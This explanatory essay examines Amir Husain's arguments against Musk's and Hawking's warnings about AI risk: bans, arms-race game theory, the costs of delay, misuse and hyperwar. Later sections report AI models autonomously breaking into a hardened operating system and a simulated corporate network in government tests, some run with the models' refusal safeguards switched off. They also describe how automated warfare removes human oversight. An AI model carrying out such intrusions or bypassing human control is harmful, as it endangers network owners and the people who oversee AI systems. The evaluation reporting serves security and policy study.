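# Amir Husain's reply to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others on AI as a threat to humanity

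## Who Amir Husain is and which warnings he answers

In 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking each warned publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur in Austin, Texas, argues in his book *The Sentient Machine* (2017), and in interviews and articles from the same years, that people exaggerate the danger and that acting on the warnings would do serious harm. The dispute is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and how to respond to it.

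Husain grew up in Lahore, Pakistan, left school after the eighth grade to write software, and had a degree in computer science at 17. He flew to Austin with two suitcases in 1996 because he wanted to work in a particular laboratory there, he told Eng for the Fortune profile *Amir Husain Is Building the Future of A.I.* (2019). In 1999 he dropped out of a doctorate to start his first company. His best-known company is SparkCognition, which he founded in 2013 and ran for about a decade. The computer maker Michael Dell was its first investor, followed by Boeing and Verizon's venture arm. By 2019 it was working with Boeing on software for flying cars, with Mitsubishi Hitachi Power Systems on a power plant meant to run itself, and with the US military. In 2022 investors valued the company at more than $1.4 billion.

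The military work grew into a separate firm, SparkCognition Government Systems, which Husain founded in 2020. *Amir Husain*, UT Austin's biography of him, lists Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, as the firm's chairman. By 2020 Husain had spent several years writing about war with John Allen, a retired four-star Marine general. They introduced the term "hyperwar" for war in which AI makes most of the decisions at machine speed, and in 2018 they and several co-authors published a book with that title. Husain published *The Cybernetic Society* in 2025. He now chairs a venture incubator and has founded a company that makes humanoid robots.

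Husain sold AI to industry and to the military, and restrictions on AI could have cost him money. That is a reason to be careful where his case rests on his own estimate of AI's dangers or benefits. But it does not refute him, because an argument that nobody could enforce a ban depends on its premises, whatever the person making it sells. He also tells the public some things, especially about jobs, that a salesman would be unlikely to choose to say.

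### What Musk and Hawking said, and what they asked for

Musk made his best-known remark about AI on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department. According to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field himself. Musk answered that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he added, and he compared its developers to the man in the stories who has the pentagram and the holy water and is sure he can control the demon.

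Musk's proposal for dealing with the threat was mild and took one sentence. ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* quotes him as "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", maybe national and international, to keep people from doing "something very foolish". In the version that CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, published within days, this sentence comes directly before the one about the demon. Headlines focused on the demon, and reporters made the proposal sound firmer than it was. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, omitting "inclined" and "maybe".

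In July 2017, a few months before Husain's book came out, Musk warned again about AI, calling it an "existential risk for human civilization". Kasriel and Cianciolo (2017) took that phrase as the starting point for their reply, *Why Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*.

In December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about a new version of the system that let him speak, which used a basic form of AI. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he reasoned that a machine that matched human intelligence could redesign itself faster and faster. He said people depend on slow biological evolution, so they could not keep up and the machines would supersede them.

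In 2016, Hawking described both his hopes and his fears about AI in a speech at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research institute. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* provides the transcript. He saw no deep difference between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers could in theory equal human intelligence and then exceed it. Such machines might help to end disease and poverty and to repair some of the damage that industry had done to nature. They might also bring powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for a few people to oppress the many, great economic disruption and, some day, an AI with a will that conflicts with ours. Powerful AI would therefore be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and he did not claim to know which. He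 called for more research, as he had since 2014.

Much of the thinking behind the alarm came from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people might pursue goals that are fatal to them. In *The Sentient Machine*, Husain lists Bostrom, Henry Kissinger and Bill Gates among the people sounding the alarm. He quotes a 2015 Reddit post in which Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. Gates wrote that he could not understand why some people were unconcerned.

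Musk leaned towards oversight, Hawking wanted research, and Gates wanted people to take the matter seriously, but none of these remarks asked for a ban on AI. Musk and Hawking did sign an open letter, which Husain mentions, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. A prominent call to halt the development of AI itself came in March 2023, more than five years after Husain's book, when, as Brookings recounts, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". Musk, who had promised money to the AI laboratory OpenAI in 2015, later founded his own AI company, xAI, which Fortune (2023) reports he presented as partly a way to prevent human extinction.

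Husain often argues against a stronger demand than the one Musk made. In January 2018 the radio host Jeff Schechtman asked him how to respond to people who spread fear, "people like Elon Musk". Husain replied, "So what are you going to do? Ban AI?" and explained why no ban would hold (WhoWhatWhy, *Be Afraid or Be Involved*, 2018). In the book he sets out to show that suppressing AI research, or putting it under "draconian regulation", would be "incredibly harmful to us as a civilization". Musk's "some regulatory oversight" is much milder than either. Even if Husain is right that bans fail, lighter rules might still work.

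### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Husain and the people he answers are often talking about different kinds of AI. He sorts AI into three kinds, which he explained to WhoWhatWhy's listeners through the field's history. The field's founders, who met at Dartmouth College in the 1950s, expected that writing programs that think like people would not be very hard. They misjudged which tasks would be difficult for a computer. Playing grandmaster chess, which seems to take great intellect, turned out to be easier than exploring and learning about the world as a curious three-year-old does.

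By 2018, engineers had built only artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), which means programs that are capable within one domain. A program that can beat a grandmaster at chess, for example, cannot drive a car, find the objects in a picture or hold a conversation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single program that could learn about sports, law and art, and go on learning, as a person does. Husain described it as the original dream of the field. Artificial superintelligence would have the same general ability, but far beyond the human level. He said in the interview that researchers were not "at the cusp" of general AI and were nowhere near superintelligence.

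Musk, Hawking and Bostrom were worried about general AI and superintelligence, but the benefits Husain describes in most detail come from narrow AI. The middle part of his book, which is the longest, covers networked devices, healthcare, computer security, warfare and finance. He discusses what he calls "Genesis AI" only in the last part. Someone can consistently want narrow AI and fear general AI, and Hawking came close to that position in his 2016 speech. To answer the warnings, Husain has to show either that general AI will not be dangerous or that nobody can have narrow AI without moving towards general AI.

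Husain's remark that general AI was not close is a weaker reply to these warnings than it may seem. Gates also thought the danger was decades away but was still concerned. Hawking gave no date, and his request for research makes most sense if there is still time to do it.

### Husain's position, and how much he concedes

Husain opens his book by arguing that the fear of AI has a long history. In 2015, around the time he spoke on AI at the South by Southwest conference in Austin, protesters marched with signs reading "Stop the Robots!" He writes that the year might as well have been 1950 or 1967, or some time in the 1800s. The steam engine and the power loom had led English writers to mourn the loss of honest manual work. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* during that upheaval, and Husain traces the unease behind it back to the biblical commandment against graven images. Following the AI historian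 Pamela McCorduck, he says people have always seen lifelike machines as either wondrous and useful or arrogant and dangerous.

This explains well why a phrase like "summoning the demon" catches on, but it is a weak reply to the warnings, because the age of a fear has no bearing on whether it is correct this time. Hawking's argument about machines that redesign themselves does not depend on Frankenstein, so a reply needs to address the argument itself.

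Husain is more generous to his opponents in conversation than the book's opening suggests. He told WhoWhatWhy that Musk is "a brilliant man" and that he wanted to give him the benefit of the doubt, since a few soundbites could not convey Musk's whole view. But he objected that talk of demons is "unhelpful" because it frightens people and leaves them with nothing to do.

Husain also shares one of the common fears about AI. In the interview he distinguished the worry that AI will take people's jobs from the "Terminator-like" worry that it will kill them, and he agreed with the first. He argued that people contribute muscle and mind to economic labour, and that the use of muscle for significant work has fallen drastically since the steam engine began to replace it in the late 1600s. Once machines can supply mind as well, he does not expect new jobs to replace the old ones "one-to-one", and he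 dismissed as a platitude the usual assurance that new work always turns up. He expected the change to take time, with AI for now mostly helping people make better decisions, in medicine or in the courts. He wanted governments to use that time to work out a new social contract in which technology provides for people's needs and a paid job no longer measures a person's worth. His model was *Star Trek*, whose characters explore and discover things and hardly ever mention money.

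The steam engine is a weaker precedent than Husain suggests. Workers who no longer sold their muscle could sell their attention and judgement, which gained value as muscle lost it. Husain argues that people have no third contribution left to sell. He may be right, but history cannot establish what future machines will be able to do. His argument also fits poorly with his calm about the larger danger, because a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay is close to what he himself means by general AI.

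When Schechtman asked whether governments might invent token jobs supervising machines, Husain agreed that some would, and quoted a line from the film *Flight of the Phoenix* about giving people something to do when you cannot give them hope. He saw a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect, as a stopgap in many jobs, and thought that person would eventually make the work worse.

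To address the danger of killer machines, Husain recommended more investment in research on what he called safe AI and explainable AI, techniques that make smart machines safer to deploy and their decisions easier to understand. He said his own team worked on safe AI, and he argued that researchers could make progress in these areas even if the public debate never took place. Hawking also asked for research on making AI safe, so the two men are closer than the quarrel over demons would suggest, though they differ over how bad the outcome could be if that research falls short. Husain thinks people will build the technology whatever anyone prefers, so the only useful choice is to help shape it.

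### Where he makes the case, and how readers received it

Husain's fullest statement is *The Sentient Machine*. He makes the argument more briefly and candidly in the WhoWhatWhy interview, and he also discussed the book on Public Radio Tulsa and in the Talks at Google lecture series. He covers the military side in his articles with Allen: "On Hyperwar" (July 2017) and "AI Will Change the Balance of Power" (August 2018), both in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, and "The Next Space Race Is Artificial Intelligence" (November 2017) in *Foreign Policy*. He writes a column for *Forbes*, where his subjects in 2026 have included AI agents and an AI that broke into a highly secure operating system.

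Some of the book's warmest endorsements came from people with ties to Husain. The publisher's description of the paperback, Husain (2018), *The Sentient Machine*, quotes the chief technology officer of Boeing, which had a stake in SparkCognition, on the book's "serious arguments about risk and potential". Robert Work, later the chairman of Husain's defence company, wrote the opening pages. Library Journal's *The Sentient Machine*, a short review for librarians, is more independent. The reviewer recommended the book as a rational argument that would reassure general readers who feared AI. The reviewer found Husain specific about narrow AI but "necessarily less specific and persuasive" about general AI, because we probably could not understand such a mind. The reviewer also reported that Husain dismisses the worry that human lives might become inconsequential as a rhetorical distraction from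 the good AI will do. In the interview, two months after publication, Husain spent much of his time on what people will live for once machines do their work.

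## Whether AI could be banned, and what holding it back would cost

Husain made his case against a ban most fully to WhoWhatWhy. His argument that holding AI back would do harm by delaying the remedies it could bring is mostly in the book.

### Why Husain expects a ban to fail

Husain told WhoWhatWhy that scientific progress does not depend on any one scientist. If Albert Einstein had never been born, he said, other physicists would still have found special and general relativity, "perhaps a decade or two" later. Abdus Salam and Steven Weinberg worked separately in different countries, reached the same conclusion and shared a Nobel Prize with Sheldon Glashow. Husain takes such cases to show that technology is inevitable.

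He then asked whether China or Russia would comply with a ban. If either claimed to comply, Americans probably would not believe it, and it would not believe the Americans. No government would risk being the only one without the technology, he argued, so all would carry on "behind closed doors". Husain compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off cooperating.

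Husain also did not think inspectors could catch people who broke a ban. Building a nuclear reactor means moving a lot of earth and putting up huge buildings, so other countries can see the work from space and have plenty of warning. AI developers program on laptops or desktops, and an outsider cannot tell what they are working on.

Husain cited the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval) as an example of governments failing to agree. The delegates meet under a convention that has more than a hundred member countries. He said they had just failed, for the third or fourth year running, to agree on what an autonomous weapon is. He thought this was partly because the question is hard and partly because many of the countries had made too much progress with such weapons to want a ban.

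Husain advises people to take part, because even those who think Musk has a point cannot control the other seven and a half billion people on the planet.

The physics examples do not support all of this. They show that a discovery rarely depends on one person, but Salam and Weinberg worked when physics was encouraged and no government was trying to stop them. Husain's guess about relativity also allows for a delay of ten or twenty years, which many people who fear superintelligence would welcome. And a ban would apply to building things, which is easier to prevent than knowing how to build them. Physicists in many countries understand how a nuclear bomb works, yet most countries have never built one.

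In the book, Husain argues that human curiosity makes invention inevitable. "Is invention inevitable? I believe it is," he writes, in a passage that a reader quoted on Goodreads. Another reader agreed with him about bans but complained that he ends every chapter by warning that less scrupulous groups will do the research if others stop. A third objected that most intelligent people who worry about AI don't expect to reverse its development and want to know how to go ahead safely.

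### The prisoner's dilemma with numbers

Husain's strongest argument is the one about rivals, and a small example shows what it depends on. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to develop advanced AI. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A develops** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by developing and 3 by refraining. If B develops, A gets 2 by developing and 1 by refraining. A does better by developing in both cases, and the same is true for B. Husain describes this situation, in which both develop and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both refrained.

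So far the example leaves out the danger Musk and Hawking warned about. Suppose advanced AI might escape everyone's control, and that because of this risk each country loses an expected 2 points if either one develops it.

| | B refrains | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **A develops** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now A does better by refraining if B refrains, since 3 is more than 2. If B develops, A still does better by developing, since 0 is more than −1. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if the countries trust each other, and a race is stable if they do not. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

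Whether A should refrain depends on the size of the danger and on how much A trusts B to refrain too. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will refrain, and let *L* be the expected loss from the danger. A can expect 3*p* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *p*) from refraining and (4 − *L*)*p* + (2 − *L*)(1 − *p*) from developing. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *pL* − 1, so A should refrain whenever *p* is greater than 1/*L*. If the loss is 2, A has to think it more likely than not that B will refrain. If the loss is 4, a probability just above one in four is enough. Husain is right if the loss is below 1, because A then does better by developing even if it is certain that B will refrain.

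The example assumes that a second developer adds nothing to the danger. If racing made both countries less careful, and this raised the expected loss by more than 1 point, A would do better to refrain even if B went ahead. But governments act on how great they believe the danger is. If B's leaders think it is negligible, they will develop AI regardless of what A does, and A will then have a reason to do the same.

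Husain's conclusion therefore depends on how large the danger is and on whether each side can check what the other is doing. He cannot use the prisoner's dilemma to show that the warnings are irrelevant, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is small.

### Chinese and American spending

Trust also depends on what each side believes about the other. Husain said that China's government had allocated $150 billion to AI over the next five years. He estimated American spending at roughly $5 billion over the same period, based on budgets of $1.1 billion in 2015 and $1.2 billion in 2016.

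The Chinese figure is probably a mistake. China's State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's targets are for the size of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Ma (2017) converted the 2030 target to $147.9 billion in a China Daily report, *Plan to put China in AI industry vanguard*. Husain did not name a source, but the match with his figure suggests that someone turned a thirteen-year target for the industry's size into five years of government spending.

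Better estimates of Chinese spending are much lower than the $30 billion a year that Husain's figure implies. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, started from the Chinese finance ministry's figures for science. They used lists of grants and calls for proposals to estimate what share went to AI, then added a rough allowance for military research. Their total for 2018 was between $2 billion and $8.4 billion. They warned that it was reliable only to an order of magnitude, but they were fairly confident that China was not spending tens of billions a year. They also concluded that Chinese spending was of the same order of magnitude as the US government's planned spending for 2020.

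Comparing government spending also leaves out most US investment in AI, which is private. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, US public contracts and grants for AI totaled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, while US private investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

The dilemma remains even after the correction, because a rival can be dangerous without outspending a country thirty to one. But an American official who believed Husain's figure would think China unlikely to hold back, and in the example above that belief is enough to start a race.

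### Whether anyone could check

Husain's contrast between the reactor and the laptop made more sense in 2018 than it does now. Companies train the most capable AI systems of 2026 in data centres with huge numbers of specialised chips. In November the International Energy Agency warned that data centres' energy demand could double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). A large data centre needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and years of building work, so in this respect it is more like Husain's reactor than his laptop.

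Inspectors could not identify a violation just by seeing the building, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. They would need access to the site or reliable records of what its chips had been doing, and a suspicious government might refuse both.

The falling cost of AI supports Husain's case. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The decline slows from about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a level of performance to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

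These are the costs of running a finished model. The cost of training one may not fall as fast. To illustrate, if training costs did fall 13-fold a year, a training run that cost $1 billion today would cost about $77 million next year, $6 million the year after and less than $500,000 the year after that. Inspectors who could spot the $1 billion run would have little chance of spotting the $500,000 one. Governments would have to keep lowering the size of project they looked for, until they were watching ordinary businesses and universities.

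Husain's argument therefore works well against a ban on all AI research, which would have to reach every programmer with a laptop, but less well against a limit on the largest training runs, which governments could probably police for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The UN talks do not settle the matter either. Delegates there had to agree on how little human control makes a weapon autonomous, which is a matter of degree, whereas a limit on training could be a specific amount of computation. Husain's other explanation for the deadlock is more worrying, because governments that are doing well with a technology may not want any limit on it, however clearly defined.

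### What delay would cost

Husain's case for the benefits of AI begins with his own illness. As a student in Austin, he woke one morning with a pain like a knife going through his right eye socket. It was the first of many cluster headaches, a rare condition, and over the years the bouts lengthened from days to months. About two years before he finished the book, he had an attack so bad that he took more medicine than he should have. His vision clouded, and the last thing he remembers is telling his wife to call 911.

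Husain woke up in hospital. His neurologist, Reddiah Mummaneni, had searched a database of medical research and found a paper describing one or two patients who had received a very high dose of a steroid through a drip. Mummaneni warned him that the treatment could have serious consequences. Husain read the paper and agreed at once. The attack soon stopped, and after four months the pain had gone.

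Husain says he was lucky to get this doctor, who happened to type the right words into the search, find the right paper and have time to read it. By his figures, Medline, the database many doctors use, was growing by 300,000 references a year, far more than any person could read. He adds that some diseases are too rare to attract the best researchers, so patients may never get the attention they need. He argues that machines could and "must" give them that attention.

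The story is weak evidence about the treatment, because cluster headaches come and go, and Husain says his own had disappeared for one, two and five years at a time without his knowing why. But he uses the story to make a point about searching, and it supports that point well. The falling costs that Roodman and Bye measured strengthen the point about rare diseases, because it may be worth spending a few dollars on computing for a problem that would not justify a year of an expert's time.

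A program that searches medical papers is narrow AI, however, and neither Musk nor Hawking wanted to stop anyone from building one. The story counts against slowing general AI only if the best remedies will come from general AI. Some people at the leading companies believe they will. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, started out as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he moved into AI in 2014 because he had become convinced that it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. He expects great benefits and serious risks from the same technology. If he is right, a limit on the largest training runs would delay some cures.

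According to Library Journal's summary of the book, Husain sees AI as the best hope for problems in energy production, finance and security, as well as in medicine. On security, a Goodreads reviewer reports that he cites the cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab, which was identifying about 323,000 new malicious files a day, up from 70,000 in 2011. He concludes that only AI can protect people from AI, because no team of human programmers could keep up with that many files. Delaying AI in this field would hurt defenders most if attackers ignored the rules.

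Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), written eleven years before *Superintelligence*, gave a reason to accept even a very long delay. Bostrom agreed that delay causes losses, and on a scale far beyond anything in Husain's book. If people could one day settle other galaxies, every second of delay loses an enormous number of potential lives. But galaxies last billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, whereas extinction would lose all future lives. Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants to maximize total happiness, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

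This depends on counting people who do not exist yet. A patient in pain today gains nothing from the settlement of distant galaxies. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom weighed the interests of people who are alive now, which makes a large difference even in a rough calculation. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Suppose, very generously to Husain, that advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. If every death counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. A reduction of one full point would justify waiting about sixteen months, instead of 10 million years.

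So delay can do people alive today more harm than good, and Husain is right to take that harm into account. But even on assumptions that favour him, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made AI only slightly safer. To rule out such a delay, he would have to show that the risk is tiny, or that researchers would not use the extra time to reduce it.

### How little one company's pause may change

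*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to the essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give staff time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

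Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI will advance, expect the delay to make very little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

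This supports Husain's view that one party's restraint achieves little while others carry on. It does not test an agreement that binds everyone, and Lifland estimates larger effects for broader rules. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any company may use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Lifland projects that if such a rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

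Amodei agrees with Husain that AI development cannot be halted. He calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks people can do more than take part in it. He wants laws that slow the leading companies down, and he wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

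Lifland thinks Amodei gives up on a pause too soon. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries will probably need an agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show the Chinese government that the United States is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

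## Whether people who misuse AI are a greater danger than AI itself

Husain's distrust of rivals also leads him to rank misuse, meaning harm that people cause deliberately with AI, as a greater near-term danger than a system that acts against everyone's intentions. Tad Friend (2018), in *How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?*, an essay for The New Yorker, quotes Husain's claim in *The Sentient Machine* that "a psychopathic leader in control of a sophisticated ANI system" poses "a far greater risk in the near term" than, in Friend's paraphrase, a rogue general AI.

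Husain wants his own side to build aggressive narrow AI as a deterrent, which Friend noticed is an unusual remedy. People who fear misuse usually want to limit access to the technology, and people who fear accidents want to regulate the machines. Husain thinks his side has no real choice: "we must fight AI with AI." Friend replied that, if so, AI is already forcing people to develop stronger AI.

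Whether people who misuse AI are a greater danger than AI itself is a separate question from whether defenders need AI. Someone who agrees that tyrants are the nearer danger may still prefer to keep the best systems away from them, and defenders might need AI even if misuse were the smaller danger.

### Malware and the speed of attack

Husain's example from computer security is the growth in malicious software. Kaspersky Lab counted 323,000 new malicious files a day, or nearly four every second. If each file took an analyst ten minutes, the company would need more than 6,700 analysts working eight hours a day, every day of the year.

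That is a good but modest argument for automation. A program can sort many new malicious files because they are slight variations on old ones. Such a program is narrow AI, which the warnings were not about.

In April 2026 Husain gave a more alarming example in his *Forbes* column, about FreeBSD, a free operating system that Netflix uses to deliver video and that underlies the PlayStation. According to the text under the article's title in OODA Loop's *AI Just Hacked One Of The World’s Most Secure Operating Systems*, an AI built a complete attack from only a security advisory, a notice describing a known flaw. It hijacked processes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, delivered its own code in pieces over the network, and gained a "root shell", which gives an intruder full control of the machine. Barrientos reports in *An AI Just Hacked a Hardened Operating System* that such work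 now takes hours instead of weeks and costs hundreds of dollars in computing.

Software makers publish advisories so that customers will install the repair, but attackers can use the same advisories to find the flaw. A company that installs repairs within a week was fairly safe when attacks took a month to write, but it is not safe when they take an afternoon. Husain is right that human working speed has become a weakness, but the answer in this case is to install updates faster, which requires automation but no weapon. "Fight AI with AI" covers everything from malware filters to armed robots, and a good case for using the filters does not justify using the robots.

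### The attack on Zero Energy

Stronger evidence about attackers came in December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. With advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for computer security, its staff had built Zero Energy, a simulated office network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests they had planted a weak route for the models to find, but this time they did not. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

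Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and a technical fault cut off a twelfth. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and wrote their own tools, behaviour the AI Security Institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. In April the institute had concluded only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

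Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders, so the test could not measure whether the models would have escaped notice.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.

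The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. They had no internet access. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models can probably do more than this test required.

The cost matters most for Husain's argument. A government that obtained such a model without its safeguards could attack thousands of networks for less than the price of one fighter aircraft, and would not have to recruit thousands of skilled hackers first. Criminals could afford it too, so the danger extends beyond psychopathic leaders.

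### Whether defenders gain as much

AI also gives defenders new ways to find and rule out security flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. An ordinary test runs a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input within a stated range, and a computer checks each step. For one library, the proof rules out memory errors in certain test programs for any input up to a set size. For comparison, experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

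A proof helps defenders because attackers cannot get round it by working faster, as they can with a faster malware filter. But it covers only the property that someone chose to prove. It offers no protection against intruders with stolen passwords, who account for many intrusions. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four leading companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

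Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told defenders in September that AI would help attackers more, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes a victim's server, but a hospital that lets an agent shut down suspicious machines may lose a ward's records to a false alarm. The NCSC has reported more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of them exploiting a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Repairs have also sped up. Richard Horne, who heads the agency, said that the developers of Linux, a free operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its kernel in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

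Defenders therefore do need AI, as Husain argues, but having it does not guarantee that they keep up. Developers can also help them by controlling access, as Friend mentions. OpenAI, for example, reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for security specialists it has approved. The advantage from such control does not last long. An entry in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that two recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Still, a few months' head start helps defenders a lot, because they can now find and repair flaws in days. Limiting access gives them time and AI lets them use it, so the two policies work better together than Husain's "no choice at all" suggests.

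### The submarine and hyperwar

Husain's example from war is harder to address with security measures such as patches and passwords. In the book, he imagines a North Korean submarine with a nuclear missile approaching the United States. A swarm of autonomous undersea vehicles is close enough to stop it, but may have to act before a human chain of command can reach a decision.

The scenario illustrates what he and General John Allen call hyperwar. Their argument builds on the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a model of combat devised by the American air force strategist John Boyd. The swarm's sensors pick up a sound (observe), and its software identifies the source as a hostile submarine preparing to fire (orient). A person or a machine chooses a response (decide), and the swarm carries it out (act). A side that completes its loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished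 responding to the previous one.

Machines can shorten every step of the loop, which leaves the person who has to approve the decision as the slowest part. The research firm NSI, summarising a talk the two men gave to a US Defense Department programme in December 2021, records that the time for a complete loop may fall almost to zero. Their 2017 article "On Hyperwar" includes short scenes of such battles. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes swarms that fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and on computer networks, and make decisions without people.

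The submarine example helps Husain in one respect, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater and an underwater swarm may be unable to get permission in time, even if an admiral is waiting to give it. But a submarine travelling at 10 knots needs about three weeks to cross the Pacific, so commanders who detect it early can decide in advance what the swarm may do. They would have only minutes if they detected the submarine late or it suddenly prepared to fire.

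Speed also leads to mistakes. Suppose the swarm meets 10,000 harmless contacts for every submarine that is about to fire, and mistakes only one harmless contact in a thousand for an attacker. It would still attack ten harmless contacts for each real attacker. Some of those ten might be Russian or Chinese submarines, and sinking one could start the nuclear war that the swarm was there to prevent. A person who takes five minutes to check each contact could prevent those ten mistakes, but may be too late to stop the real attacker.

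### When both sides take people out of the loop

Husain's account of hyperwar also describes how people could lose control of AI. Suppose a human check takes 30 seconds and the enemy's machines respond in five. Each navy then has a reason to remove the check, even though neither wants to give up control of its weapons, much as each player in the prisoner's dilemma has a reason not to cooperate. Soon no one on either side can intervene before the fighting has spread. This doesn't require general AI or a machine with its own goals. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) themselves predict a conflict so automated that it ends up "minimizing human control over most decisions".

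Husain's best reply is that people can keep the important decisions while machines make the fast ones. Friend's essay mentions a working example, the Phalanx gun on American warships, which fires automatically at missiles that come within two and a half miles. Its mistakes are limited because the crew decides when to switch it on and it has a short range and a narrow task. Allen and Husain also want the United States to adopt safer and more explainable AI. A country that keeps a slow human check while its enemy does not may lose, leaving its people under the control of the enemy's machines.

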